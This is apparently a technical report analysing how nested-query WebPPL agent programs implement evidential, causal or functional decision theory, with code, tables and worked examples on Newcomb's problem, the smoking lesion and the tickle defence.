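Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, object to this kind of program. In their story, Bob and Alice want to meet, but Bob has left his phone at home. There are two bars, and each of them usually picks the first one 55 percent of the time. The program for Alice draws her bar, draws Bob's, conditions on the two being the same, and returns hers:

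```
P(first bar) = (0.55 × 0.55) / (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45) = 0.3025 / 0.505 = 0.599
```

Tolpin and Dobkin call this irrational, because if Alice wants to meet Bob and knows that he favours the first bar, even slightly, she should always go there. They are also puzzled by the number 0.599, since it is the share of chance meetings that would happen in the first bar if Alice didn't adjust her habits at all. Alice meets Bob 50.5 percent of the time if she keeps to her habits, 51.0 percent if she follows the program, and 55 percent if she always goes to the first bar.

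They find two faults in the program. First, it treats a future meeting as already observed, as though Alice knew in each case where Bob was. They connect this fault to Newcomb's problem. Second, it expresses her wishes in two incompatible ways, using a probability for the choice of bar and an absolute requirement for the meeting.

Alice's program does not follow EDT, although conditioning on a meeting makes the two look similar. In every run that survives the `condition`, Alice and Bob are in the same bar, so her choice predicts his perfectly, much as the choice in Newcomb's problem is correlated with the forecast. Conditioning also raises the program's probability that Bob is at the first bar from 55 to 59.9 percent. But before any conditioning on a meeting, Bob's choice is independent of Alice's, so her chance of meeting him is 0.55 at the first bar and 0.45 at the second under both EDT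 and CDT. Setting aside her habits, both theories would send her to the first bar every time. The program gives 0.599 instead because it uses the probabilities of success as frequencies of choice, weighted by her habit as the action prior.

Tolpin and Dobkin make a related criticism of the program by Seaman and colleagues. Suppose Alice has no favourite bar and wants to avoid Bob. She should always go to the second bar, where she will avoid him 55 percent of the time. They say the method used for the chaser and the runner has her choose the second bar only 55 percent of the time, yet counts her as avoiding Bob every time, because it conditions her choice on the bar he is expected to pick. If she really chose this way, she would avoid him 50.5 percent of the time.

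The usual defence is that such programs describe people who choose imperfectly. Evans and colleagues use softmax for the same reason, and note that researchers have tested it on human decisions. They recommend a large `alpha` for an agent who is supposed to be optimal. On this reading, 0.599 describes someone who tends towards the right choice without thinking the problem through.

That is a fair answer for Alice, whose program at least ranks the bars correctly. It doesn't work for Tom in the single-query program, because his preference for Italian is not a random error, and the recommended large `alpha` makes it stronger. Evans and colleagues explain in a later chapter that softmax covers random errors but not systematic ones. Their example of a systematic error is Fred, who smokes every day, knows the risks and keeps trying to quit.

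The problem also affects anyone who uses the program to infer Tom's tastes. With a uniform action prior, the single-query agent chooses French at most 60 percent of the time, whatever its utilities, because even a good meal, the outcome that most favours French, is only 1.5 times as likely if Tom chooses French as if he doesn't (0.9 against 0.6). An observer who watches Tom eat French food on 89 evenings out of 100 could not fit this model to his choices, but could easily fit the nested one.

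Tolpin and Dobkin reject the defence for another reason. If Bob eats scrambled eggs on 60 percent of mornings and porridge on the rest, they see no reason to call the porridge a mistake. They would rather treat a mixed habit as a preference in its own right and express the wish to meet as a probability too. Let p be the probability that Alice would choose Bob's bar if she knew his plans and had no favourite of her own. The program then uses stochastic conditioning, which conditions on a whole distribution instead of on a single observed value. If q(y) is the probability of value y in that distribution, a run x has its weight multiplied by:

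```
e^( sum over y of  q(y) × log P(y | x) )
```

The average is now inside the exponent. With p at 0.9 and Bob at the first bar 55 percent of the time, the weights are 0.55 × 0.9^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 for the first bar and 0.45 × 0.9^0.45 × 0.1^0.55 for the second, so Alice goes to the first bar with probability 0.604. This probability is almost the same as before, but it now depends on how much she wants to meet Bob. It approaches 1 slowly as p approaches 1, and is still only 0.71 at p = 0.999. The nested softmax program gives identical results if a meeting is worth log(p/(1 − p)) and the first bar is worth log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, more than the second. Tolpin and Dobkin set out to do without rewards, but their remedy averages before weighting the action, as `softMaxAgent` does.

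### When an inner query can be removed

Inner queries are slow, so programmers like to remove them. Zhang and Amin (2022), in *Reasoning about “Reasoning about Reasoning”*, developed a formal theory of when two programs with nested queries are interchangeable. One standard equivalence they list explains most of what happens. Running code directly gives the same result as putting it in an inner query, drawing one sample from that query, and multiplying the outer run's weight by the total weight of the inner runs. They call this total the model evidence.

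In the coin example from the start of the report, the outer query drew n as 2 or 3, and the inner query kept only the sequences with exactly n heads. The model evidence is 3/8 for n = 2 and 1/8 for n = 3. Removing the inner query therefore makes n = 2 three times as likely as n = 3, raising its probability from 1/2 to 3/4. If the model evidence had been equal for both values, it would have cancelled and the answer would have stayed the same.

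The model evidence of the inner query cancels in the original version of the Bob and Alice story, which Stuhlmüller and Goodman used to introduce nested queries. Alice prefers café A with probability 0.8, and Bob prefers it with probability 0.45. Alice draws a café, draws Bob's café from a nested query about him, and conditions on a match, while Bob reasons about her in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Zhang and Amin prove that deleting the inner queries does not change the result. Alice and Bob cannot communicate, so Alice's draw does not affect her reasoning about Bob, and the model evidence of that reasoning is the same whichever café she has drawn.

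The result is easy to check at depth 2, where Alice considers a Bob who considers an Alice who considers Bob's habit. With nested queries, the odds in favour of café A are 4 × 0.818 = 3.27 for the innermost Alice, 0.818 × 3.27 = 2.68 for Bob and 4 × 2.68 = 10.7 for the outer Alice. With everything in one query, all four draws have to match, and the odds are (0.8 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.45)/(0.2 × 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.55), which is also 10.7. The nested version is faster here because it can store and reuse the result of each inner query. Its running time grows linearly with depth, while the flat version's grows exponentially.

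Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, reach a similar result using diagrams in which a shaded box marks each place where probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. They add a rule for deleting a box that only checks a random draw against a known value, provided that every value has a positive probability. For the meeting game, where both players share one prior over locations, they use an older rule to merge the nested boxes into one. At depth n, Alice's probability for each location is then proportional to the prior raised to the power 2n, and Bob's to the power 2n + 1. With Tolpin and Dobkin's prior of 0.55 for the first bar, Alice goes there with probability 0.599 at depth 1 and 0.88 at depth 5. This probability approaches 1 as the depth grows, but only because the program keeps multiplying in the same prior.

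The cancellation fails when the action affects what the inner query is about. Zhang and Amin's other examples include robots that plan a path by reasoning about their own later choices. A robot's move changes where it will be when it next chooses, which changes the model evidence of the query about that choice. Zhang and Amin state that no version without nested queries is equivalent. Programmers can still move code into or out of the inner query, and one such change made planning about 100 times faster at 14 steps.

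These results don't justify removing the inner query from `softMaxAgent`, because they apply to programs that draw a sample from the inner query, and `softMaxAgent` takes an `expectation`. This is true even though the inner query has no `condition` or `factor`, so its model evidence is 1 for every action. Replacing the expectation with a sample produces the single-query program, which changes Tom's choice of restaurant. The replacement is safe if each action's utility is certain, or if the hidden state doesn't depend on the action and the difference in utility between any two actions is the same in every state, as in the two-box problem with an independent box. Zhang and Amin's robots draw one cost per run and weight the run by e to the power of minus that cost. If their moves have random results, they average exponentials even though their queries are nested.

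### Averaging first in longer plans

Tolpin's 2026 paper extends the average-first approach to problems with many steps. Its method infers a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and gives each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward. It therefore averages over the randomness in the environment before taking the exponential. For a single decision, this is exactly the choice rule of the standard nested program with a uniform prior and `alpha` set to 1.

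The method can access the environment only through a simulator, so it estimates each policy's expected reward from simulated runs, and lucky states could again have too much influence. Tolpin's algorithm simulates a small population of runs in parallel, each with its own policy, and repeatedly copies the runs with high rewards and drops the others. If random outcomes are drawn separately for each run, a risky policy that happens to get good outcomes will replace a safer one. Tolpin therefore makes the runs share random outcomes, so two runs that take the same action in the same state, on the same numbered visit, move to the same next state.

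He tested this on a small grid where the agent moves in the intended direction only half the time. A swamp worth −5 lies next to the starting square, and a goal worth 5 lies diagonally beyond. The sensible first move is away from the swamp. The inferred policy mostly made that move with shared luck, but with separate luck it frequently took the shortest path to the goal, past the swamp. This is the same effect as Tom's preference for the Italian restaurant, even though this program's stated objective averages utility correctly.

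Tolpin's method and the nested program no longer agree when a decision involves more than one step. In another of Tolpin's examples, one action ends the game with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and half the time returns the agent to the same choice. Tolpin's method gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73, because an agent whose policy is to pass it up will do so every time. A standard alternative, which draws a new action on each visit and adds a bonus for randomness, gives it 0.55. A nested program that calls itself to draw its later actions, like the one Evans and colleagues published in 2015, also draws a new action on each visit but has no such bonus. It gives about 0.65 if the game can go on long enough. All three methods make the rewarding action the more likely choice.

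## When the action and the outcome share a hidden cause

The two-box programs so far have used a coin flip unrelated to the choice to determine what is in the opaque box, so they have had no real predictor. Adding one requires something that influences both the choice and the box's contents. A simple candidate is a disposition, a settled tendency to one-box or two-box that the predictor can read and the agent usually acts on.

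The code below contains the parts of such a model. The disposition will come from a fair draw, `uniformDraw(actions)`. The box is full exactly when the disposition is to one-box, and the action matches the disposition 90 percent of the time.

```
var actions = ['opaque only', 'both'];

var drawAction = function(disposition) {
  var other = (disposition === 'both') ? 'opaque only' : 'both';
  return flip(0.9) ? disposition : other;
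};

var payoff = function(disposition, action) {
  var opaque = (disposition === 'opaque only') ? 10 : 0;
  var visible = (action === 'both') ? 1 : 0;
  return opaque + visible;
};
```

There are four possible runs:

| Disposition | Action | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0.45 | 10 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0.05 | 11 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.45 | 1 |

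The agent one-boxes with probability 0.5, and the probability that it one-boxes and the box is full is 0.45. The predictor is therefore right 90 percent of the time when the agent one-boxes. The same calculation gives 90 percent when the agent two-boxes.

Philosophers often discuss this structure through medical examples. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a world in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer a parasite that makes people ill and also attracts them to cats, because smoking is known to cause cancer in the real world. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so EDT advises against it. CDT recommends it, because petting the kitten doesn't cause the infection. Many people who are happy to one-box find EDT's advice about the kitten absurd, so a programmer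 may want to know which kind of agent a program contains before using it on problems other than Newcomb's.

### Program (a): the inner query redraws the disposition

Programs (a) and (b) share the outer query of the standard nested program. Here it takes the scoring function as an argument:

```
var choose = function(score) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
    factor(alpha * score(action));
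    return action;
  });
};
```

In program (a), the inner query draws a new disposition for each run and takes the candidate action as an argument:

```
var scoreA = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
    return payoff(disposition, option);
  }));
};
```

As with the unconnected coin, the box is full in half the runs for either candidate action. The scores are again 5 and 6, and with `alpha` at 1, `choose(scoreA)` returns two-boxing with probability 0.731.

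EDT also gave these numbers when the coin was unconnected, but it does not give them here, because this world model contains a correlation between action and box. `scoreA` ignores that correlation because it never calls `drawAction`, the only function that expresses it. The program replaces the line that normally produces the action, which is an intervention. Stern describes the same operation on a causal graph as breaking the arrow from the gene to smoking while leaving the arrow from the gene to cancer in place. Program (a) is therefore a CDT agent.

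### Program (b): the inner query conditions on the action

Program (b) runs the whole world model, including the line that produces the action, and keeps only the runs in which the simulated action equals the candidate:

```
var scoreB = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
    var simulated = drawAction(disposition);
    condition(simulated === option);
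    return payoff(disposition, simulated);
  }));
};
```

For one-boxing, the surviving runs have probabilities 0.45 (payoff 10) and 0.05 (payoff 0). The inner query rescales these to 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 9. For two-boxing, the surviving runs have probabilities 0.05 (payoff 11) and 0.45 (payoff 1), which rescale to 0.1 and 0.9, so the score is 2. With `alpha` at 1, `choose(scoreB)` returns one-boxing with probability 1/(1 + e^−7), or about 0.999.

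Program (b) implements EDT. Only the inner query has changed. The action still arrives as an argument, and the program still averages utility before weighting the action. A programmer could easily write program (b) without having EDT in mind if the simulator already includes people, for instance because it was built from records of what they did and what happened to them. The natural way to find out what follows an action in such a simulator is to look at the runs that contain that action.

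The scores of 9 and 2 are correct only if `drawAction` describes how this agent chooses. Suppose program (b) runs in a world where a coin has fixed both the disposition and the box, but `choose(scoreB)` makes the choice instead of `drawAction`. The program one-boxes almost always, whatever the coin showed. The box is full half the time, so the program wins 5.00 on average. Program (a) would average 5.73 in the same world. If instead the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about what each program actually does, program (b) wins 8.99 on average and program (a) wins 3.88.

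Everitt and colleagues accept a version of this tension in their formal model, where the agent follows a fixed rule for acting but its model of the world must leave its actions uncertain. They also assume that this world model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent. Anyone auditing program (b) has to check that assumption separately, because a correlation in records of other people's choices may not hold for the program's own choices.

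### Program (c): everything in one query

Program (c) removes the inner query and weights each run by its own payoff:

```
var programC = function() {
  return Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
    var action = drawAction(disposition);
    factor(alpha * payoff(disposition, action));
    return action;
  });
};
```

With `alpha` at 1, the weights are:

| Disposition | Action | Probability × e^payoff | Weight |
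|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0.45 × e^10 | 9,911.9 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0.05 × e^11 | 2,993.7 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.45 × e | 1.2 |

One-boxing has a total weight of 9,912 out of 12,907, so the program returns it with probability 0.77. Someone who ran this program once might conclude that it was a noisy EDT agent. Raising `alpha`, which should reduce the noise, shows otherwise. The table gives the probability of one-boxing under each program, with program (d), described below, in the same column as (c):

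| Alpha | Program (a) | Program (b) | Programs (c) and (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Program (c) never one-boxes more than 84 percent of the time, and it prefers two-boxing once `alpha` passes about 2.2.

Exponentiating utility favours lucky outcomes, so the two rows with a full box hold 99.99 percent of the total weight. In those rows the disposition is to one-box, which makes one-boxing nine times as likely as two-boxing, but the extra 1 from the visible box multiplies the weight of two-boxing by e^alpha. The odds in favour of one-boxing are therefore very close to 9/e^alpha, which is 3.3 to 1 when `alpha` is 1. The reversal comes when the odds are even, at `alpha` = ln 9, or about 2.197.

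Program (c) therefore behaves as if the agent already knew that the box was full and that it had a one-boxing disposition. Its choice then depends on its habit of one-boxing and the extra 1 it would get from taking both boxes, but not on the size of the prize. With 100 in the opaque box instead of 10, EDT's scores become 90 and 11, but program (c) still one-boxes with probability 0.77.

Program (c) responds to the predictor's accuracy, but it needs a more accurate predictor than EDT does before it favours one-boxing. With a predictor who is right 60 percent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 6 under EDT and two-boxing has 5. But program (c), with `alpha` at 1, one-boxes with probability 0.36, because the habit favours one-boxing by 1.5 to 1 and the visible box favours two-boxing by 2.7 to 1.

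At very low values of `alpha`, the program resembles EDT because e^(alpha × U) is close to 1 + alpha × U, so averaging the exponentials gives nearly the same ranking as averaging the utilities. At high values, it picks the action that CDT recommends, but it does so because that action can yield 11, the largest payoff in the table. The program follows neither theory, though a test at a single value of `alpha` can make it look as if it does.

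### Program (d): the disposition in the outer query

Program (d) has an inner query and takes an expectation, but its outer query draws the disposition before the action:

```
var programD = function() {
  return Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
    var action = drawAction(disposition);
    var score = expectation(Infer(function() {
      return payoff(disposition, action);
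    }));
    factor(alpha * score);
    return action;
  });
};
```

The disposition and the action already have values when the inner query starts, and together they determine the payoff. The inner query therefore returns 10, 11, 0 or 1 without averaging. The `factor` line gives each run the same weight as in program (c), and the outer query returns one-boxing with probability 0.77.

Nesting therefore doesn't keep a program causal, because an inner query averages only over the variables it draws itself. If the payoff also depended on luck drawn in the inner query, program (d) would average over that luck, while program (c) would exponentiate it. Both programs would still shift weight towards the favourable disposition, because both draw the disposition in the query that contains the `factor`.

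It's easy to end up with program (d) when modelling a population whose members differ. *Social cognition*, a textbook chapter that works through Sally's vending machine in WebPPL, shows a safer arrangement. In one example, an observer doesn't know how the machine works but thinks that Sally does. The program draws the machine's settings in the observer's query, then passes them to the nested query that represents Sally's choice. Sally's query rescales its own weights before returning anything, so her wish for a cookie can't make a generous machine more likely.

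In the box problem, that arrangement draws the disposition in a third, outermost query and passes it to the agent's query as a fixed value. Half the population then has each disposition, as the world model requires. Program (d) instead gives 99.99 percent of the population a one-boxing disposition, only because one-boxers find full boxes.

### Functional decision theory and the disposition

The code models the disposition as a coin flip that happens before the agent deliberates, and it doesn't run the agent's decision function to produce it. Intervening on that function's output changes the action but not the box's contents, so FDT assigns 5 to one-boxing and 6 to two-boxing here and two-boxes, as CDT does.

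Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the same distinction between a predictor and a lesion. In their version of the smoking case, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. They say the agent should smoke, because the lesion does not model the agent's reasoning, but should one-box with a predictor who does model it. They support the distinction with a thought experiment about binding promises. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before the predictor makes a forecast, because the promise causes a more favorable forecast. The same agent would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because the promise doesn't remove the lesion.

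The same question applies to the code above. Binding the agent means overwriting the result of `drawAction`, but `payoff` reads the disposition, so the box stays the same. If "disposition" was meant to stand for what the agent's own reasoning would conclude, the code models the problem incorrectly, and the line that draws the disposition should call that reasoning instead of flipping a coin.

### The tickle defence

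Some evidential decision theorists deny that their theory recommends one-boxing. Ellery Eells made the best-known argument for this, the "tickle" or "metatickle" defence, in the early 1980s. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an agent who feels a tickle exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, the choice provides no further evidence about the box.

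Real agents don't get such tickles, but Eells thought that they have something just as good. Whatever the hidden cause is, he assumed that it can only affect a rational agent's choice by way of the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the information about the hidden cause that the choice could provide. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in formulas. With A for the act, C for the common cause, S for the state of the world and T for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires:

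```
P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)    (C affects the act only through T)
P(A | C) = P(A | not C)                (the agent is certain of T)
P(C | A) = P(C | not A)                (independence is symmetric)
P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)              (the act and the state are linked only by C)
```

The last line means that, given T, the act is no evidence about the state, so EDT's formula uses the same probabilities as CDT's and the two theories agree.

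In program (b), the defence takes one more line. Suppose that the agent has found out its disposition by introspection and that the program holds it in a variable called `ownDisposition`. The inner query becomes:

```
var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
var simulated = drawAction(disposition);
condition(disposition === ownDisposition);
condition(simulated === option);
return payoff(disposition, simulated);
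```

For an agent with a one-boxing disposition, only one kind of run survives for each candidate action. One-boxing scores 10 and two-boxing scores 11. For an agent with a two-boxing disposition, the scores are 0 and 1. Two-boxing scores 1 higher in both cases, so the program two-boxes with probability 0.731 when `alpha` is 1, like program (a). The line `condition(simulated === option)` no longer changes the probability that the box is full.

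The disposition in this program is the common cause itself, while Eells's argument needs only the beliefs and desires through which the cause acts. If the model has a separate desire that depends on the disposition and alone determines how likely each action is, an agent that conditions on that desire still scores two-boxing higher by 1. The agent may remain unsure what is in the box, but its choice tells it nothing more about the contents.

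### Whether agents know their own dispositions

The defence depends on self-knowledge, which decision theory doesn't obviously require. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by the evidentialist philosopher Arif Ahmed, objects that a rational agent has to choose the act that maximises expected utility by its actual beliefs and desires, and that it could always do so without knowing what they are.

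The agent programs in this family fit that description well. `softMaxAgent` calls `utility` to score each outcome, so its choices depend on its utilities. But it has no line that conditions on those utilities, and no random variable that represents them unless a programmer adds one.

Partial self-knowledge doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent has an introspective sense of its disposition that is right with probability x. Program (b) then starts by assigning the reported disposition probability x instead of 0.5. If the report is "one-box" and x is 0.9, then P(full | one-box) is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988, and P(full | two-box) is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The scores are 9.88 and 6, so EDT still one-boxes. It two-boxes only if x exceeds about 0.988. With Newcomb's usual payoffs of a thousand and a million, x would have to be about 0.9999.

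Ahmed suggests that an agent who doesn't know its desires could learn them by deliberating. On this view, an agent who decides to smoke becomes confident that it will smoke, and can infer from this that it has the desire to. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* replies that this inference comes either too early or too late. While the agent is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Once the agent is certain, it has already made up its mind, and its expected utility conditional on not smoking is undefined.

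The second half of that reply describes a real failure in program (b). If the world model gives a candidate action probability 0, no run passes `condition(simulated === option)`, and the inner query has no distribution to return. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every action have positive probability in every hidden state. The code above meets the requirement because `drawAction` departs from the disposition one time in ten. If a programmer changes 0.9 to 1 and also adds the introspection line, one of the two actions will have no score.

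### Slips and unstable choices

The one-in-ten departures raise a further problem, because the defence assumes they are unconnected to the box. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* discusses a case by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and one prisoner's slips are strongly correlated with the other's. A prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires still doesn't know whether he will slip, so his act remains evidence about what the other will do.

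Such slips can occur in the two-box problem. If the predictor foresees 8 out of 10 of them and fills or empties the box accordingly, an agent that knows it has a one-boxing disposition scores 10 for one-boxing. Two-boxing would be a slip, which the predictor has probably foreseen, so its expected score is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3. For an agent with a two-boxing disposition, one-boxing scores 8 and two-boxing scores 1. One-boxing scores 7 more in both cases, so the introspection line has not brought EDT into agreement with CDT.

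Ahmed answers a similar case, in which a gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. He says that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. For a programmer, this means conditioning on the variable for the attempt, not the one for the finished act. This seems like the right fix, but the model has to contain both variables.

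Eells's original argument assumed a conjunctive fork, in which the common cause's two effects are independent once the cause is known. The disposition model has this property, but the model with foreseen slips doesn't. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober, 1986) defends evidential decision theory without that assumption. Huttegger models deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent's evidence about its own choice feeds back into its expected utilities. He concludes that EDT and CDT still conflict only where agents expect not to be fully effective, which fairly describes someone who expects to slip.

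Even this more limited agreement depends on the problem. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or pay 1 to flee to Aleppo, and survival is worth 10. Khan finds that this kind of deliberation ends in two-boxing in Newcomb's problem however the agent's self-knowledge builds up, but that in Death in Damascus the result depends on how it builds up.

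The introspection line shows why that case is harder. If Death goes wherever the traveller is disposed to go, conditioning on a disposition to stay gives 0 for staying and 9 for fleeing, while conditioning on a disposition to flee gives 10 for staying and −1 for fleeing. The program therefore always recommends the opposite of the traveller's disposition. If the traveller follows the recommendation, `drawAction` no longer describes the traveller.

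### When the scorer and the chooser follow different theories

Programs (a) and (b) have the same outer query but follow different decision theories, which suggests that the inner query determines which theory a program follows. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, proves a result that explains when this is so. He models reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as an agent that picks actions to maximise a score from an overseer. The score is the overseer's estimate of how much utility the agent has achieved, which the overseer can compute by conditioning on the action, as EDT would, or by intervening on it, as CDT would. The agent can likewise maximise its expected score in either way, so the system contains two decision theories that may differ.

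Whether the overseer's or the agent's decision theory determines the action depends on what the overseer sees. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees how much money the agent has won. It can base its estimate on the money alone, so only the agent's decision theory affects the action. With the small payoffs, an agent that conditions on its action expects scores of 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, while an agent that intervenes expects 5 and 6.

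In the other version, the money goes unseen into something the agent values. The overseer learns only which action the agent took, so it gives each action a fixed score. An evidential overseer scores the two actions 9 and 2, and a causal overseer scores them 5 and 6. The agent prefers the higher-scoring action whichever decision theory it uses itself.

The proofs rest on the law of total expectation, which says that the average of the estimates one would make with more information equals the estimate one makes now:

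```
E[ E[U | a, o] | a ]  =  E[U | a]
```

Here o is what the overseer observes. The same law holds for interventional probabilities, with do(a) in place of a.

In an agent program, the inner query corresponds to the overseer and the outer query to the agent. The inner queries of programs (a) and (b) receive only the candidate action, like the overseer who doesn't see the money, so how they compute the score determines the decision theory. Nothing else in the outer query can affect this. For example, if `choose` drew its candidate with `drawAction` instead of `uniformDraw`, this could change the action prior but not the scores. Oesterheld's result carries over to programs of this shape, except that softmax makes the action with the higher score more likely instead of certain.

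It carries over less well to program (d). There the inner query also receives the disposition and so returns the exact payoff, like the overseer who sees the money. By analogy, the outer query's decision theory should prevail, and it would if the outer query averaged the scores for each action. Those averages are 9 and 2 over runs from `drawAction`, and 5 and 6 over runs in which the action comes from `uniformDraw(actions)`. But the outer query averages exponentials of the scores, and the law of total expectation doesn't help with those. Oesterheld warns that his proofs are hard to extend to theories that don't compute an expected utility, and program (d) doesn't compute one.

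He also notes a problem for an overseer who believes in CDT. The overseer agrees that an agent who has just one-boxed has probably won 10, so conditioning on the action gives the most accurate estimate of what happened. But rewarding the agent by that estimate will teach it to one-box, so the overseer has to choose between accurate scores and the behaviour it wants. The programmer of program (a) faces the same choice, because the program's scores of 5 and 6 don't match the average winnings of 9 and 2 against a real predictor. The programmer should fix this mismatch only if they want an EDT agent.

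Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions in which every dependence comes from causation. He excludes an agent playing against a copy of itself, because the two choices remain linked even when both players know their shared source code, and ordinary causal graphs cannot represent that link.

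## When a prediction depends on the action or runs the same code

Programs (a) to (d) drew a disposition first and let it influence both the action and the box. A programmer can also put the correlation after the action, by computing the forecast from the action itself. The wording of the two-box problem invites this, because it gives the predictor's accuracy for each choice: whatever the agent does, the forecast matches it 90 percent of the time. Program (e) turns that sentence into code:

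```
var predict = function(choice) {
  var other = (choice === 'both') ? 'opaque only' : 'both';
  return flip(0.9) ? choice : other;
};

var scoreE = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var forecast = predict(option);
    return payoff(forecast, option);
  }));
};
```

`predict` is the same function as `drawAction`, and `payoff` now takes the forecast instead of the disposition. The inner query returns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for one-boxing and 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 for two-boxing. `choose(scoreE)` therefore one-boxes with probability 0.999 when `alpha` is 1.

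Program (b) had the same scores but needed a `condition` to get them. Program (e) is the unchanged standard nested program, with `predict` as one more step inside `transition`. Someone who copies the twelve lines and writes the predictor in the most literal way will get an agent that one-boxes.

### Why CDT agrees with program (e)

In program (e), the forecast takes the action as input, so intervening on the action changes the forecast. The action has no parents, so the earlier proof applies and P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)). CDT and EDT both assign 9 to one-boxing and 2 to two-boxing. A causal decision theorist who accepted this program as a true causal model would one-box, as they would if someone watched the choice and then filled the box.

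CDT's usual advice to take both boxes comes from a different graph, that of the disposition model. If the program draws actions uniformly, both models give the same joint probabilities, such as 0.45 for one-boxing with a full box and 0.05 for one-boxing with an empty box. Records of choices and box contents therefore can't be used to distinguish the models without an intervention.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes Bayesian networks, whose arrows only have to reproduce the joint distribution, from causal Bayesian networks, whose arrows must also correctly predict the effects of interventions. The paper represents Newcomb's problem as a Bayesian network with an arrow from the decision to the prediction, and notes that this arrow isn't causal. An arrow in the other direction wouldn't be causal either,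 since changing the prediction would not change the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar network, with an arrow from the act to the predisposition, and also note that the arrow isn't causal. In WebPPL, `predict(option)` is a function call, and the language has no way to mark it as a mere correlation.

### A false arrow, or the output of a function

So program (e) may contain a mistake. On this reading, `option` is a physical act, the predictor made the forecast yesterday, and the code makes a later act cause an earlier forecast. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would expose the mistake. The experimenter assigns actions at random to many similar agents, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. If half the boxes are full, the one-boxers will average 5 and the two-boxers 6. Program (a) forecasts this correctly, while program (e) forecasts 9 and 2. If the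 experimenter instead watches agents choose for themselves, program (e) forecasts the averages correctly.

The author may instead have intended the FDT reading, in which `option` stands for the output of the agent's decision function. The predictor evaluated that function earlier, and the agent evaluates it now. The prediction and the action both depend on the function's output, which is a mathematical fact, so nothing travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. No signal passes between them, but if we imagine one working properly and showing a sum other than 7336, we should imagine the other's display changing too. Their FDT agent does the same arithmetic as program (e). With Newcomb's usual payoffs and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, it calculates expected payoffs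 of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

The code is the same on either reading, but changing the story helps show which one the author intended. Suppose the 10 is good health, the 1 is the pleasure of petting a kitten, and a parasite replaces the predictor. If a programmer renames `predict` to `infect` and changes nothing else, the resulting agent almost never pets kittens. An FDT agent would pet them, since a parasite does not evaluate anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about their own graphs. Renaming the variables in the CDT graph for Newcomb's problem gives the CDT graph for the smoking case, but the FDT graph also needs the arrow from the function's output to the illness removed. A programmer who intends FDT can therefore write a line like `predict(option)` only for things that track the function's output, while one who intends EDT can write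 it for any reliable correlation.

### Calling the decision function twice

If the predictor runs the agent's code, a more explicit program would call that code in both places. The function below runs program (a), which two-boxes with probability 0.731:

```
var decide = function() { return sample(choose(scoreA)); };

var forecast = decide();
var action = decide();
```

Each call makes its own random draw and returns two-boxing with probability 0.731. The two calls agree with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 0.607, which is more than half only because both are more likely to return two-boxing. The box is full with probability 0.269 whatever the second call returns, so the action carries no information about the forecast.

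A sharper agent makes this harder to notice. With `alpha` at 3, `decide` two-boxes 95 percent of the time. The forecast is then right 95 percent of the time when the agent two-boxes but only 5 percent of the time when it one-boxes. The calls still agree in 91 percent of runs, which makes the forecast look like the predictor in the two-box problem. Checking a predictor therefore requires measuring its accuracy separately for each action.

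Memoising the function, which means storing its result and returning it on later calls, makes the two calls agree every time:

```
var sharedDecide = mem(decide);

var forecast = sharedDecide();
var action = sharedDecide();
```

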